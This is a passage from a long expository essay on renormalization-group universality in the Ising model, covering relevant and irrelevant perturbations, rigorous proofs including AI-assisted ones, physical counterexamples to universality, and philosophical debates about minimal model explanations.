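Other approximations give different values. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) removes the centre spin of each cross of five and neglects the resulting four-spin coupling, which gives a fixed point of 0.507. If the remaining pair couplings are combined into one, the formula becomes K' = (3/8) ln cosh 4K, and ν is about 0.93. Both calculations use the same Ising model, so their results differ only because of the terms each one drops. Later schemes keep more terms and are much more accurate. Even so, *Block Renormalization for quantum Ising models in dimension d=2* (2014) reports that schemes treating both directions of the grid alike come very close to ν = 1 without reaching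 it.

### Relevant and irrelevant perturbations

With many couplings, the same reasoning applies to each direction in the space of models. Near a fixed point, small deviations change almost linearly from one step to the next, so they split into independent components, like the basic shapes in the central limit theorem. A step that coarsens the lattice by a factor of b multiplies component i by an eigenvalue, written as b^(yᵢ). Many steps that together coarsen the lattice by a factor of L multiply the component by L^(yᵢ).

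A perturbation is relevant if it grows under coarse-graining (eigenvalue greater than 1, y > 0) and irrelevant if it shrinks (eigenvalue less than 1, y < 0). If y = 0, the perturbation is marginal, and the linear calculation does not determine whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same.

The critical point of the three-dimensional Ising model has two relevant perturbations, a change in temperature and a magnetic field. Their values of y follow from the exponents in the previous section, with y = 1/ν for temperature and y = (5 − η)/2 for the field. Among the irrelevant perturbations that preserve the up–down symmetry, the one that fades most slowly has y ≈ −0.83.

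| Perturbation | y | Factor after a hundredfold change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature difference from T_c | 1.59 | about 1,500 |
| Magnetic field | 2.48 | about 92,000 |
| Slowest irrelevant perturbation | −0.83 | about 0.02 |

Adding forces between second neighbours shifts T_c because the change has a component along the temperature direction. Adjusting the temperature to the new T_c leaves only irrelevant components. At most about 2 per cent of these remains at a scale a hundred times coarser, and about 0.05 per cent at a scale ten thousand times coarser.

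The relevant eigenvalues also determine the critical exponents. Suppose a three-dimensional magnet is slightly below T_c, at a fractional distance t. Coarse-graining by L increases t to L^(1/ν) t and multiplies the magnetization per spin by L^(3−y), where y is the field's exponent, 2.48. Coarse-graining stops when the rescaled t reaches some fixed value, such as 1, where the magnetization is finite and nonsingular. This happens at L = t^(−ν), so the original magnetization is proportional to t^(ν(3−y)). The exponent is therefore β = 0.630 × 0.518 = 0.326, as in the table of measured and calculated values. The other exponents follow in the same way. Scaling relations exist because there are only two relevant eigenvalues, so at most two exponents can be independent.

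As Rodriguez stresses, the critical Ising model is different from the fixed point it flows towards. The two coincide in the Migdal–Kadanoff formula only because it has a single coupling. In the full space, the fixed point is a more abstract model with many couplings, and the critical Ising model is one of many that flow towards it. These models form the fixed point's basin of attraction, and they all have the same critical exponents because the exponents depend on the eigenvalues at the fixed point, not on where a model started.

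Irrelevant perturbations still have some effect away from the critical point. At a distance t from it, coarse-graining is useful only up to L = t^(−ν), so the slowest-shrinking irrelevant perturbation is still t^(0.83ν), or about t^0.52, of its original size. That is 9 per cent at t = 0.01 and 0.8 per cent at t = 0.0001. The correction to the power law is proportional to this factor, with a constant that differs between materials. The theory therefore predicts how fast details fade, which lets an experimenter estimate how close to T_c a measurement has to be.

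### Why dimension, symmetry and range label the classes

Critical systems fall into more than one class even when all perturbations but two fade. Coarse-graining leaves some properties of a system unchanged, and models that differ in these properties can go to different fixed points. Rodriguez labels the classes by the dimension of space and the number of components of the order parameter. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) notes that physicists often call the non-essential characteristics "details".

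Dimension enters the calculation through the number of bonds between neighbouring blocks. If each block is two spins wide, neighbouring blocks are joined by one bond in a chain, two on a square grid and four on a cubic grid. Going from one bond to two changed K' = ½ ln cosh 2K into K' = ½ ln cosh 4K. Repeated coarse-graining leaves a cubic grid cubic, so it never comes to resemble a square one.

Symmetry persists for a similar reason. If the rule for choosing block spins treats up and down alike, the block spins keep the Ising model's up–down symmetry, so coarse-graining cannot produce a magnetic field if there was none at the start. The number of components matters because it determines which symmetries are possible. Spins that can point anywhere in a plane have a circle of equivalent directions, and as long as nothing breaks that symmetry, they cannot reach the Ising fixed point. If the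 crystal slightly favours one axis, that preference is relevant, so it grows under coarse-graining, and close enough to T_c the magnet behaves like an Ising model.

Fluids are not an exception, even though a real fluid lacks the symmetry between liquid and vapour that the lattice gas has, which matches the symmetry between "up" and "down" in a magnet. Physicists can absorb most of the asymmetry by choosing a suitable combination of temperature and pressure to play the part of the magnetic field, and the rest is irrelevant. An experimenter has to adjust both temperature and pressure to bring water to its critical point, because there are two relevant perturbations. In a magnet, symmetry puts the critical point at zero field, so only the temperature needs adjusting.

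The range of the forces matters only if it is unlimited. If a force reaches eight lattice spacings, repeated coarse-graining by a factor of two reduces its reach to four spacings, then two, then one, and the model then looks like one with forces between neighbours. A force that weakens as a power of distance has no fixed reach, so coarse-graining changes only its strength. If the force weakens slowly enough with distance, repeated coarse-graining never makes it negligible, and the critical exponents differ from those of the short-range model.

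### The premises

The argument that a toy model and its target share critical exponents depends on four premises.

1. The system has a notion of scale. Its parts have positions, or at least some measure of near and far, so that one can group neighbours into blocks and repeat this at larger and larger sizes.
2. Interactions are local. Each part interacts mainly with parts nearby, and the same is true of the blocks.
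3. Coarse-graining brings the critical model and the critical target to the same fixed point.
4. Only a few perturbations of that fixed point are relevant, and the modeller can either match them in the model or adjust them in the experiment.

The central limit theorem does not require a measure of distance, because when the numbers are independent, it does not matter which ones are paired. A neural network's units do not sit on a lattice, so a renormalization of neural networks would need a substitute for distance.

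Coarse-graining does not always preserve locality. Arz recounts a proof by Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal that it can produce block spins with well-defined probabilities that no energy formula with suitably local interactions can generate. In the Ising model, this happens after a single step in part of the low-temperature region. Whether the critical point is affected depends on the coarse-graining rule and is in general unknown.

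When the target is a real material, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Eigenvalues describe only small deviations from a fixed point, and the difference between water and a grid of arrows is not small. A large enough difference could put the target in another basin, or lead to a first-order transition, which has no critical exponents. Physicists usually infer the basin from dimension, symmetry and interaction range, then check the inference against measured exponents, rather than calculate the flow from the forces between water molecules. The theory makes the agreement between fluids and the Ising model much less mysterious, but for any particular fluid it still relies on such measurements.

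The critical temperature depends on where the system starts in the space of models, including the values of its irrelevant couplings, so the conclusion does not apply to it even when all four premises hold.

### Proofs and calculations

*The Ising model* (2025), an overview, calls Wilson's work a "non-rigorous but brilliant breakthrough". *Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, a review, calls the renormalization picture "highly hypothetical", but says it gave the first mechanism for universal exponents different from van der Waals's. Physicists obtained those exponents using approximations whose errors they could not fully control.

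One such calculation starts from dimension four and describes a model in terms of a smoothly varying magnetization. The term that makes the model differ from a Gaussian changes at first by a factor of L^(4−d), where d is the dimension. Above four dimensions this term shrinks, and the exponents are those of mean-field theory. Below four it grows until the flow reaches a different fixed point. In 1972 Wilson and Fisher calculated the exponents at that fixed point as a series in 4 − d. To first order ν = 1/2 + (4 − d)/12, which gives 0.583 in three dimensions, compared with 0.5 from mean-field theory and 0.630 from the best modern methods. Adding higher terms brings the result closer to the modern value, but the series does not converge and needs special summation methods.

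The conformal bootstrap gives far more precise values, with strict error bounds, but it assumes that the critical point has conformal symmetry. *Certified three-dimensional Ising critical exponents* (2026) aims to give mathematically certain intervals for four exponents, including the one that governs the slowest irrelevant perturbation. It combines the bootstrap with summed series and Monte Carlo simulation. Certified arithmetic can remove rounding errors, but the intervals would still not be proven, because they depend on assumptions and random sampling.

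Proofs are most advanced in two dimensions. Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov proved that the critical two-dimensional Ising model has the conformal symmetry that renormalization theory predicts. As Arz points out, their proof uses exact identities of the Ising model, so it does not explain why other models should behave the same way. *The scaling limit of the energy correlations in non integrable Ising models* (2012) covers models with extra interactions that rule out an exact solution. It uses a rigorous form of renormalization, in which the added interaction is irrelevant, to prove that energy correlations have the same large-scale form as in the original model. In 2012, universality of the spin exponent was still unproved. *Universality in the 2d quasi-periodic Ising model and Harris-Luck irrelevance* (2023) extends the approach to couplings that vary from place to place in a regular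 pattern that never repeats.

These proofs come closest to what someone using a toy model would want, because they show that a specific change to the model makes no difference. But they apply only to weak changes, and a real material is rarely a slightly altered square grid. They also have to be redone for marginal perturbations, which can make exponents vary continuously. *Universality for critical lines for Ising, Vertex and Dimer models* (Mastropietro, 2020) reviews a proof that exact relations between the exponents still hold in that case.

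Other mathematicians have proved universality without renormalization. They study the random-cluster model, which places random links between neighbouring sites, and the clusters these links form. A parameter q controls how strongly the model favours many clusters. The case q = 2 corresponds to the Ising model, and q = 1 is percolation, in which each link is present or absent independently. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Prove Symmetry of Phase Transitions* reports the first proof that a broad class of models is rotationally invariant at the critical point, meaning that their large-scale statistics are the same in every direction even though a lattice has preferred directions. *Universality of Large-Scale Geometry For Critical Random-Cluster Models* (2026) extends universality to a larger family of two-dimensional lattices, for every q from 1 to 4. The family includes the square, triangular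 and hexagonal lattices, so the result covers the kind of change that D. M. Burley could only test numerically in 1960. The paper nonetheless describes the renormalization group as "remaining elusive from a rigorous point of view".

Arz has now proved part of Wilson's picture for the two-dimensional Ising model. The proof concerns rules that replace a 2 × 2 block with one spin. If all four spins agree, the block spin takes their value, and if they split two against two, it is up or down with equal probability. If they split three against one, the block spin takes the minority value with probability α. For α between 0 and 1/4, the flow approaches complete disorder above T_c and complete order below T_c, as physicists expect. For α between 1/4 and 1/2, it approaches complete disorder at every temperature above zero, including those far below T_c.

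At α = 1/4, the rule amounts to picking one of the four spins at random, so the average magnetization stays the same. A smaller α strengthens the majority at each step, while a larger one weakens it until it disappears. A badly chosen rule can therefore erase the behaviour it is supposed to reveal, even if it respects the symmetry of the model and looks reasonable. Coarse-graining separates important features from unimportant ones only if someone chooses a rule that preserves the order parameter. Arz's proof also leaves out the critical point for α below 1/4, which is the case that universality depends on.

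There are fewer results in three dimensions. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) recalls proving with Michael Aizenman and Vladas Sidoravicius that the magnetization of the Ising model is zero at T_c, so the transition is continuous. The methods they revived led later to a proof that the model is "trivial" in four dimensions, meaning its large-scale limit at the critical point is Gaussian. The proof confirms a prediction of renormalization theory for four dimensions, where the Wilson–Fisher series begins.

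AI has produced some of the newest proofs. The percolation counterpart of the continuity result states that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical density of links. It had been open in dimensions 3 to 10. In August 2026 Duminil-Copin predicted that AI would probably prove it before humans did, and Spektrum's *»Fields-Medaillen-würdig«* reports that this happened within days. An Anthropic model produced the proof, according to Alonso (2026) in *Reseña de «AI solves a 'holy grail' problem from probability theory»*. The proof establishes a more general conjecture by Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan, which implies the percolation result, and the blog Combinatorics and more notes that the proof comes with a verification in Lean, a proof-checking language. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* describes how Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi also used AI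 to prove an identity between the critical exponents of jamming, the transition at which loosely packed grains lock into a rigid mass.

The percolation theorem shows that the transition is continuous in every dimension, but it does not determine the exponents or show that different lattices share them. For the three-dimensional Ising class, which includes ordinary fluids, the case for universality is still the agreement among calculations, simulations and measurements. Arz wrote in September 2026 that renormalization still lacks a complete mathematical foundation.

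## Counterexamples: where universality fails or does not apply in physics

Renormalization justifies using the Ising model for some quantities but not others, and only if the omitted details fade under coarse-graining. Physicists know many cases where this justification fails. They can usually explain why, so modellers can learn from most of these cases what to look out for.

### Quantities that depend on the lattice

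The critical temperature is never universal. *Exact Curie temperature for the Ising model on Archimedean and Laves lattices* (Codello, 2010) gives exact values for all eleven lattices made of regular polygons in which every site has the same surroundings. For three of them, the table also shows how many spins point opposite to the overall magnetization at half the critical temperature, calculated from the exact magnetization formulas.

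| Lattice | Neighbours per site | T_c (in units of J) | β | Reversed spins per 100,000 at T_c/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 1.52 | 1/8 | 47 |
| Square | 4 | 2.27 | 1/8 | 98 |
| Triangular | 6 | 3.64 | 1/8 | 148 |

The number of neighbours does not determine T_c either, as *A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) points out. The kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, has four neighbours per site like the square grid, but its critical temperature is 2.14J. The exponents stay the same, however. Codello found the same logarithmic singularity on every lattice, and *Critical properties of two dimensional fully anisotropic Ising model on various lattices* (Khachatryan and Sedrakyan, 2026) derives β = 1/8 for the kagome lattice too.

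The last column shows that the lattices disagree far from the critical point, even at the same fraction of T_c. At half of T_c, the correlation length on the square grid is only about a third of a lattice spacing, so there is no range of scales between the two over which coarse-graining could remove the details of the lattice.

Some properties even differ between samples of the same material. A bar under tension usually breaks at its worst flaw, where a crack starts to grow. Two bars from the same batch can therefore have different fracture strengths, and a model of the average material cannot predict either one.

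### Long-range interactions

The coupling between two spins can weaken with distance r as 1/r^(d+σ), where d is the dimension and a smaller σ means a longer reach. We can write the magnetization as a sum of waves, each with wavenumber k, or 2π divided by the wavelength. Forces between neighbours give each wave an energy proportional to k², and the long-range force adds a term proportional to k^σ. At long wavelengths k is small, so the term with the lower power is larger. From this, Michael Fisher, Shang-keng Ma and Bernard Nickel concluded in 1972 that long-range forces change the critical exponents when σ is below 2.

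A year later J. Sak argued that this comparison uses the wrong short-range term. *Crossover duality for the quantum long-range Ising chain* (2026) explains Sak's argument that fluctuations at the short-range critical point turn k² into k^(2−η), but coarse-graining cannot alter the k^σ term. The boundary then lies at σ = 2 − η, which is 1.75 in two dimensions and 1.964 in three. Below this boundary, the exponents change continuously with σ until they reach their mean-field values at σ = d/2. Long-range forces can also create a transition, as in Ising's chain, which becomes magnetic at low temperatures if its couplings weaken more slowly than 1/r².

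Ordinary fluids are safe under either rule. The attraction between neutral molecules has an energy that falls off as 1/r⁶, so σ = 3.

Physicists still disagree about which of the two proposed boundaries is correct. *One-dimensional long-range Ising model* (2025) calls Sak's view the most widely accepted, and the simulations in *The boundary between long-range and short-range critical behavior* support it. However, Xiao, Liu and colleagues simulated two-dimensional grids up to 8,192 spins wide in *On Sak's criterion for statistical models with long-range interaction* (2025) and found η = 0.293 ± 0.003 at σ = 1.875, where Sak's rule predicts 0.25. They put the boundary at σ = 2, as does a calculation in *The 4-ε Expansion for Long-range Interacting Systems* (2026).

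*The long-range Ising CFT* (Zheng, 2026) extends the series that starts from the mean-field end. At Sak's boundary in two dimensions, the series gives 1/ν = 0.995, close to the short-range value of 1. Xiao and colleagues also found 1/ν close to 1 there, so this result does not distinguish their position from Sak's. They disagree with Sak about η, and Zheng assumes Sak's formula for η.

The simulations are also weaker evidence than their small error bars suggest. If Sak is right, the long-range term at σ = 1.875 fades only as L^(−0.125), so 42 per cent of it remains after a thousandfold change of scale. A grid of 8,192 spins may be too small to show the final exponent.

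### Impurities and the Harris criterion

Real crystals contain foreign atoms frozen at random positions. In 1974 A. Brooks Harris found a test for whether a small number of these impurities changes the exponents. *Disorder in quantum many-body systems* (2018) derives it by dividing the magnet into blocks as wide as the correlation length ξ. The blocks contain slightly different numbers of impurities, so each has its own local critical temperature. By the central limit theorem, the spread of these temperatures shrinks as ξ^(−d/2). The distance t from the critical point shrinks as ξ^(−1/ν).

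If the spread shrinks faster than t, the blocks behave more and more alike near the critical point. If it shrinks more slowly, some blocks will eventually be above their own critical temperature while others are below theirs, and the pure critical behaviour cannot persist. It therefore persists only if dν > 2, which is equivalent to α being negative, since α = 2 − dν.

The three-dimensional Ising model fails this test, with 3ν = 1.89 and α = +0.110. The Heisenberg model passes, and helium's universality class barely passes, with 3ν ≈ 2.015. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* reports that experiments on helium with impurities find the same exponents as in pure helium. Among the standard models of magnetism, only the Ising model has a positive α in three dimensions, according to *Critical exponents of the three dimensional diluted Ising model*, so in principle even the smallest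 concentration of impurities should change its exponents.

Experimenters can test this by mixing manganese fluoride or iron fluoride, both uniaxial magnets, with nonmagnetic zinc fluoride. Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues compare such measurements with their own simulations in *Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems*.

| | ν | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Ising model | 0.630 | 0.326 | +0.110 |
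| Diluted Ising model, simulated | 0.683 ± 0.002 | 0.354 ± 0.001 | −0.049 ± 0.006 |
| Diluted magnets, measured | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.350 ± 0.009 | −0.10 ± 0.02 |

The diluted magnets form their own universality class, whose exponents do not depend on the concentration of impurities. For years simulations seemed to show that the exponents varied with concentration, but physicists had mistaken slowly fading corrections for a failure of universality. The slowest-fading irrelevant perturbation in this class has y ≈ −0.33, so about 22 per cent of it remains after a hundredfold change of scale, compared with 2 per cent in the pure model.

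In the two-dimensional Ising model α is zero, so the criterion does not determine whether impurities change the exponents. *Ising exponents in the two-dimensional site-diluted Ising model* concludes that the exponents stay the same, with logarithmic corrections that make them appear to vary. The criterion also assumes that impurities in different places are independent. *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) explains that disorder with long-range correlations averages out more slowly, so it can change exponents that independent impurities would not.

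### The eight-vertex model

In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved a model whose exponents vary continuously with the strength of one coupling. It places an arrow on every edge of a square grid and allows only the eight arrangements in which an even number of arrows point into each corner. Krčmár and Šamaj (2016), in *Critical properties of the eight-vertex model in a field*, translate it into two Ising grids that interlock like the black and white squares of a chessboard. A coupling J'' between groups of four spins, two from each grid, connects them. With

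μ = 2 arctan(e^(2J''/T_c))

the exponents are

ν = π/(2μ)

β = π/(16μ)

If J'' is zero, the two grids are independent, μ is π/2, and the exponents are those of the Ising model, ν = 1 and β = 1/8. If J'' is a tenth of T_c, ν drops to 0.89 and β to 0.111. As J'' increases further, ν approaches 1/2 and β approaches 1/16.

The cause is that J'' is a marginal perturbation. Near the point where the grids separate, coarse-graining by a factor of b multiplies J'' by b^(α/ν), as it does the variance of the impurity disorder. Since α is zero in two dimensions, this factor is 1, and J'' stays marginal even in the exact solution. *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (2016), a memoir by Franz Wegner, describes the result as a line of fixed points. Each value of J'' leads to a different point on the line, with its own exponents.

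Part of universality still holds. The ratio β/ν is 1/8 for every J'', and η is always 1/4, so the magnetization is a universal function of the correlation length but not of temperature. Physicists call this weak universality. The nonuniversal behaviour also depends on the model's symmetry. When Krčmár and Šamaj applied fields along both directions of the grid, the ordinary Ising exponents returned, except for two special combinations of fields.

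In other models, different exponents vary. Makoudi and Delfino (2026), in *Criticality in the disordered N-color Ashkin-Teller model*, studied several coupled two-dimensional Ising models with random disorder and found a line of fixed points along which the magnetic exponents vary while the thermal exponents keep their Ising values. *Full nonuniversality of the symmetric 16-vertex model on the square lattice* (2020) describes a relative of Baxter's model in which even weak universality fails. The paper also lists a few real materials with varying exponents, including solutions of micelles, which are clusters of soap-like molecules.

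### Dangerously irrelevant variables

A variable is dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but a modeller still cannot set it to zero. The standard example is the Ising model above four dimensions. Near the critical point, its free energy as a function of the magnetization m is roughly

f = −½ t m² + ¼ u m⁴

Just below T_c, f has its minimum at m = √(t/u). Above four dimensions, the coefficient u is irrelevant under renormalization and shrinks as L^(4−d), as in Wilson and Fisher's calculation. But if u is zero, f has no minimum and m grows without limit.

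Ignoring u also gives the wrong exponent. In five dimensions, scaling without u predicts β = 3/4. But by the time coarse-graining stops, u has shrunk in proportion to t^(1/2), which increases m by a factor of t^(−1/4). The correct exponent is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the mean-field value.

Real magnets can have a similar problem. Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues note that a uniform magnetic field puts a diluted antiferromagnet in the class of Ising models with a random field at each site. That class has a zero-temperature fixed point, at which temperature is dangerously irrelevant. So before deleting an irrelevant term, a modeller has to check that the quantity of interest approaches a finite limit as the term goes to zero.

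### First-order transitions

At a first-order transition the correlation length normally stays finite, so coarse-graining can remove details only up to that length. There are also no critical exponents to compare. For example, when water boils at atmospheric pressure, its density drops by a factor of about 1,600, and the Ising exponents do not help predict this drop.

Continuous and first-order transitions can be hard to tell apart. The two-dimensional random-cluster model has a continuous transition for q up to 4 and a first-order one for larger q. At q = 10 the correlation length at the transition is about 11 lattice spacings, but at q = 5 it is about 2,500. Someone simulating the q = 5 model on a grid 500 sites wide could easily mistake its transition for a continuous one and report critical exponents for it.

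### Two limits on the method

Coarse-graining normally works because sharp changes from one site to the next raise the energy, so low-energy states are smooth and a coarse description captures them. In fracton-type lattice models, named after excitations that cannot move freely, low-energy states need not be smooth. *The low-energy limit of some exotic lattice theories and UV/IR mixing* (Gorantla, Lam and colleagues, 2021) studies a model with an angle at every site. Its interaction energy depends only on a combination of the four angles around each small square, and this combination stays the same when all the angles in a single row or column turn by the same amount. Neighbouring rows can therefore differ sharply without raising the interaction energy.

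As a result, large-scale behaviour depends on the lattice and on the order in which one takes limits. The energies of certain states go to infinity if the lattice spacing shrinks while the sample size stays fixed, but they go to zero if the sample first becomes infinitely large. In a related model, *Fractonic plaquette-dimer liquid beyond renormalization* (2021) finds that the exponent of a correlation depends on a length on the scale of the lattice. Coarse-graining may still work for these models in a different form. *Fractonic Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition from a renormalization group perspective* (2022) adapts the procedure to their unusual symmetries.

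The other limit is on predicting where a flow ends. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, analysed a quantum model on a square grid whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program. They proved that a computer can carry out every coarse-graining step efficiently, and that the flow always ends at one of two fixed points, one resembling an Ising model in a magnetic field and the other a critical XY model. But no algorithm can determine in every case which of the two the flow will reach, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

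This is worse than chaos, where knowing the starting point more precisely allows a longer prediction. Here even exact knowledge of the starting point is not enough to predict the flow, and two flows can stay close for an uncomputably large number of steps before they separate. The model was designed for the proof, so it is no reason to doubt the classification of water or xenon. But it does rule out a general method for computing any system's large-scale behaviour from its microscopic description.

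### Crossover

A system can appear to belong to one universality class until it gets closer to its critical point, where it behaves like a member of another. This is called crossover, and it happens when a relevant perturbation starts out small. *Phase Transitions in Disordered Systems* (2010) describes crossover in a magnet with impurities. When the correlation length is shorter than the typical distance between impurities, most correlated regions contain none, and the magnet behaves like a pure one. Closer to T_c, each region contains many impurities, and they change the magnet's critical behavior.

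In an Ising magnet, disorder changes the exponents only very close to the critical temperature, because its variance relative to t² grows only as t^(−0.11). If the variance starts at a tenth of the value needed to change the exponents, it reaches that value only at t of about 10⁻⁹, which is as close as the helium experiment on the Space Shuttle came. Halving a small concentration of impurities makes the affected range of temperatures more than 500 times narrower. A nearly pure crystal will therefore show the pure Ising exponents in any ordinary experiment, although in theory the exponents change closer to the critical temperature.

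Experiments on diluted Heisenberg-like magnets also often give critical exponents that change with concentration and temperature, even though, by the Harris criterion, dilution should not change the magnets' universality class. *Effective critical behaviour of diluted Heisenberg-like magnets*, by Dudka, Folk and colleagues, calculates such changing exponents from the renormalization flow and shows that they converge to those of the undiluted magnet.

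### What to check before using a minimal model

Suppose a physicist wants to use the Ising model to predict β for xenon. β is a critical exponent, so it can be universal, and the transition at xenon's critical point is continuous. The sample is three-dimensional, its order parameter has one component, and the forces fall off fast enough with distance. Pure xenon has no frozen-in impurities, and the three-dimensional Ising fixed point has no marginal perturbation like the one in Baxter's model. The Ising model should therefore predict β close to the critical point, but not xenon's critical temperature or its density far below that temperature.

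Manganese fluoride with a substantial amount of zinc fails one of these checks because the zinc atoms are frozen in place and α is positive, so the right minimal model is the diluted Ising model. If the sample contains only a trace of zinc and the measurements stop at t = 0.0001, the pure Ising model will predict them better.

The physicist therefore needs to know both the final class and whether the experiment gets close enough to the critical point to observe it. One test is to refit the exponent while leaving out more and more of the data furthest from T_c. If the value keeps changing, it is not yet the exponent of any class. A stable value is more reassuring, but it can still belong to a class that the system would leave closer to T_c, as with the nearly pure magnet.

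## Philosophical analysis: what a minimal model explains

Philosophers of science mostly accept that the Ising model predicts xenon's critical exponents, but they disagree about why it also explains them, given how little the model resembles xenon. The disagreement matters to anyone who uses toy models, because each side implies a different standard of evidence for these models.

### Batterman and Rice's thesis

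On the standard view, an idealized model explains something if it accurately represents the factors that make a difference. Batterman and Rice call every view of this type a "common features account", whether the features are causes, mechanisms or mathematical structures. They object that such accounts give a single answer to two questions: how accurate a model has to be and what makes it explanatory. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, they argue that a minimal model may need some accuracy, but that its explanatory power comes instead from an account of why the details that differ between systems in a class do not affect their large-scale behaviour.

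Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a toy model of a flowing fluid. (It differs from the lattice gas that physicists derive from the Ising model, whose particles have no velocity.) *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich, 2018) describes the rules. Particles sit on a lattice where every site has six neighbours. Each particle has one of six directions and moves one site that way at every step. If particles collide with zero total momentum, their directions turn by 60°. Two particles that meet head-on therefore leave along a different line, while their number and total momentum stay the same.

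The motion in this crude automaton looks very much like that of a real fluid when averaged over thousands of particles and steps. Engineers calculate fluid motion with the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as continuous, without individual molecules. For smooth flow through a pipe, both the equations and the automaton give a parabolic velocity profile, in which the fluid is at rest at the wall, fastest in the middle, and at three quarters of its top speed halfway between.

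According to Batterman and Rice, the automaton and the fluids it imitates have three features in common. Particles influence only their neighbours (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry). They think that merely listing these features leaves three questions open:

1. Why does the behaviour require these features?
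2. Why are the remaining details irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different fluids have these features in common?

They answer all three questions with renormalization. Coarse-graining takes many different systems to the same fixed point. This shows that the differences between the systems do not matter and, as a by-product, identifies the features that do.

The symmetry in this example supports their case better than a bare list suggests. A fluid has no preferred direction, but the automaton's lattice has six, so the model lacks the fluid's symmetry at the scale of single particles and acquires it only in its large-scale flow. An older automaton on a square grid, with four directions, also conserves particles and momentum, but its large-scale flow depends on the grid's orientation. Nobody could tell from the rules alone that six directions are enough and four are not.

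Batterman and Rice take a second example from biology. In 1930 R. A. Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents disposed to have sons get more grandchildren and males become more common. The advantage disappears at equal numbers if sons and daughters take the same parental resources to raise. If a son takes twice as much, the balance is at two daughters for every son. The argument works for species with very different mating habits, but it involves no lattice and no change of scale. Batterman and Rice describe the kind of account a biologist should look for, but, as Povich points out, they do not name the method that would replace renormalization here.

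### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections, and McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers each of them.

One objection is that belonging to the same class is symmetric. If it lets the Ising model explain xenon, it should also let xenon explain the Ising model, and no scientist explains a simple model by pointing to a messy real substance. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice are trying to explain a pattern, such as why many different fluids share one value of β. Neither the model nor any single fluid explains the other. This reply removes the asymmetry problem, but accepting it means granting that the model explains nothing by itself, because the explanation is the argument that puts the model and the fluids in one class.

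Lange also argues that the account becomes the kind of view it was meant to replace, because flowing to the same fixed point is itself a shared feature. McKenna accepts that one could call it a common feature, but replies that it does not settle how accurate a model has to be, so the account still separates the two questions that common features accounts merge. That reply is correct given Batterman and Rice's definition, though it makes the disagreement partly verbal. Whatever we call this property, we need a renormalization argument, or measured exponents that stand in for one, to find it. We cannot find it by comparing a grid of arrows with a flask of xenon.

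The last objection is that raising a further question does not make an explanation fail. Lange thinks a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody has explained why the fluid has that symmetry. McKenna answers that without the broader account, the match between automaton and fluid could be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to trust it. They could still use the automaton to calculate and predict.

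Physicists were in this position with the Ising model in the 1960s. Rodriguez points out that deriving xenon's exponents from its universality class takes the class for granted. Batterman and Rice have a different task in mind, which is to explain why the class exists.

### Povich's alternative

Povich doubts that renormalization can answer the three questions, arguing that it shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. For example, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this does not explain why. Renormalization also does not explain why water has no preferred direction while some liquid crystals do. The liquid crystals have one because their rod-shaped molecules tend to line up, and finding this out requires studying those particular fluids.

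Povich also argues that a minimal model can explain without answers to these questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. Once we know that shape is what matters, a model sphere explains the rolling. We do not need a theory of colour to show why red and green apples roll alike, and we do not need to know why fruit and bowling balls are both round. If a shared feature had to be explained before it could explain anything, whatever explained it would need explaining too, and so on without end.

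On Povich's account, a model explains a behaviour by accurately representing the features on which the behaviour depends, whether or not they are causes. The model should therefore let us say what would happen if those features were different. Renormalization is the method for finding those features and proving that they are the relevant ones.

The point about water and liquid crystals seems right, since renormalization cannot explain why xenon's order parameter has one component. But in the other criticism, Povich underestimates what the calculations provide. In the central limit theorem, skewness fades because its denominator, the cube of the standard deviation, grows faster than its numerator, the third cumulant. The calculation therefore shows both why the detail fades and how fast. The colour of an apple has no comparable rate, so the rolling example leaves out the most informative part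 of renormalization.

### What depends on what

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, answers both Lange and Alexander Reutlinger, who holds that fluids and magnets behave alike because they share a dimension and a symmetry. Batterman agrees that they share these features but asks why these two matter and others do not. He quotes Michael Fisher's remark that if a huge computer solved the quantum equations for a material and produced the right exponent, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

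Batterman's definition of universality comes from Kadanoff, who imagined a parameter λ that gradually turns one system into another. For instance, λ could be the strength of the coupling between second neighbours divided by that between nearest neighbours. Let m₀(B, t) be the magnetization near the critical point when λ is zero, as a function of the field and the distance from the critical temperature. If changing λ keeps the system in the same class, the magnetization becomes

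m = a m₀(bB, ct)

where a, b and c are constants that depend on λ. The curve is stretched, but its form is the same, and so is β. An explanation of universality therefore has to show why the form is stable under such changes, and why changing the dimension or the symmetry does alter it. This also answers the worry about endless demands, because Batterman asks for an explanation of these two features only because universality consists in the claim that nothing else matters.

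Relying on matching exponents can lead to mistakes, as in one of Batterman's own examples. Using data that Kadanoff published in 1971, Batterman puts superfluid helium (β = 0.359) in the same class as carbon dioxide and xenon (β = 0.35). But helium belongs to the XY class, which we can tell immediately from the symmetry of its order parameter, though not from these measurements.

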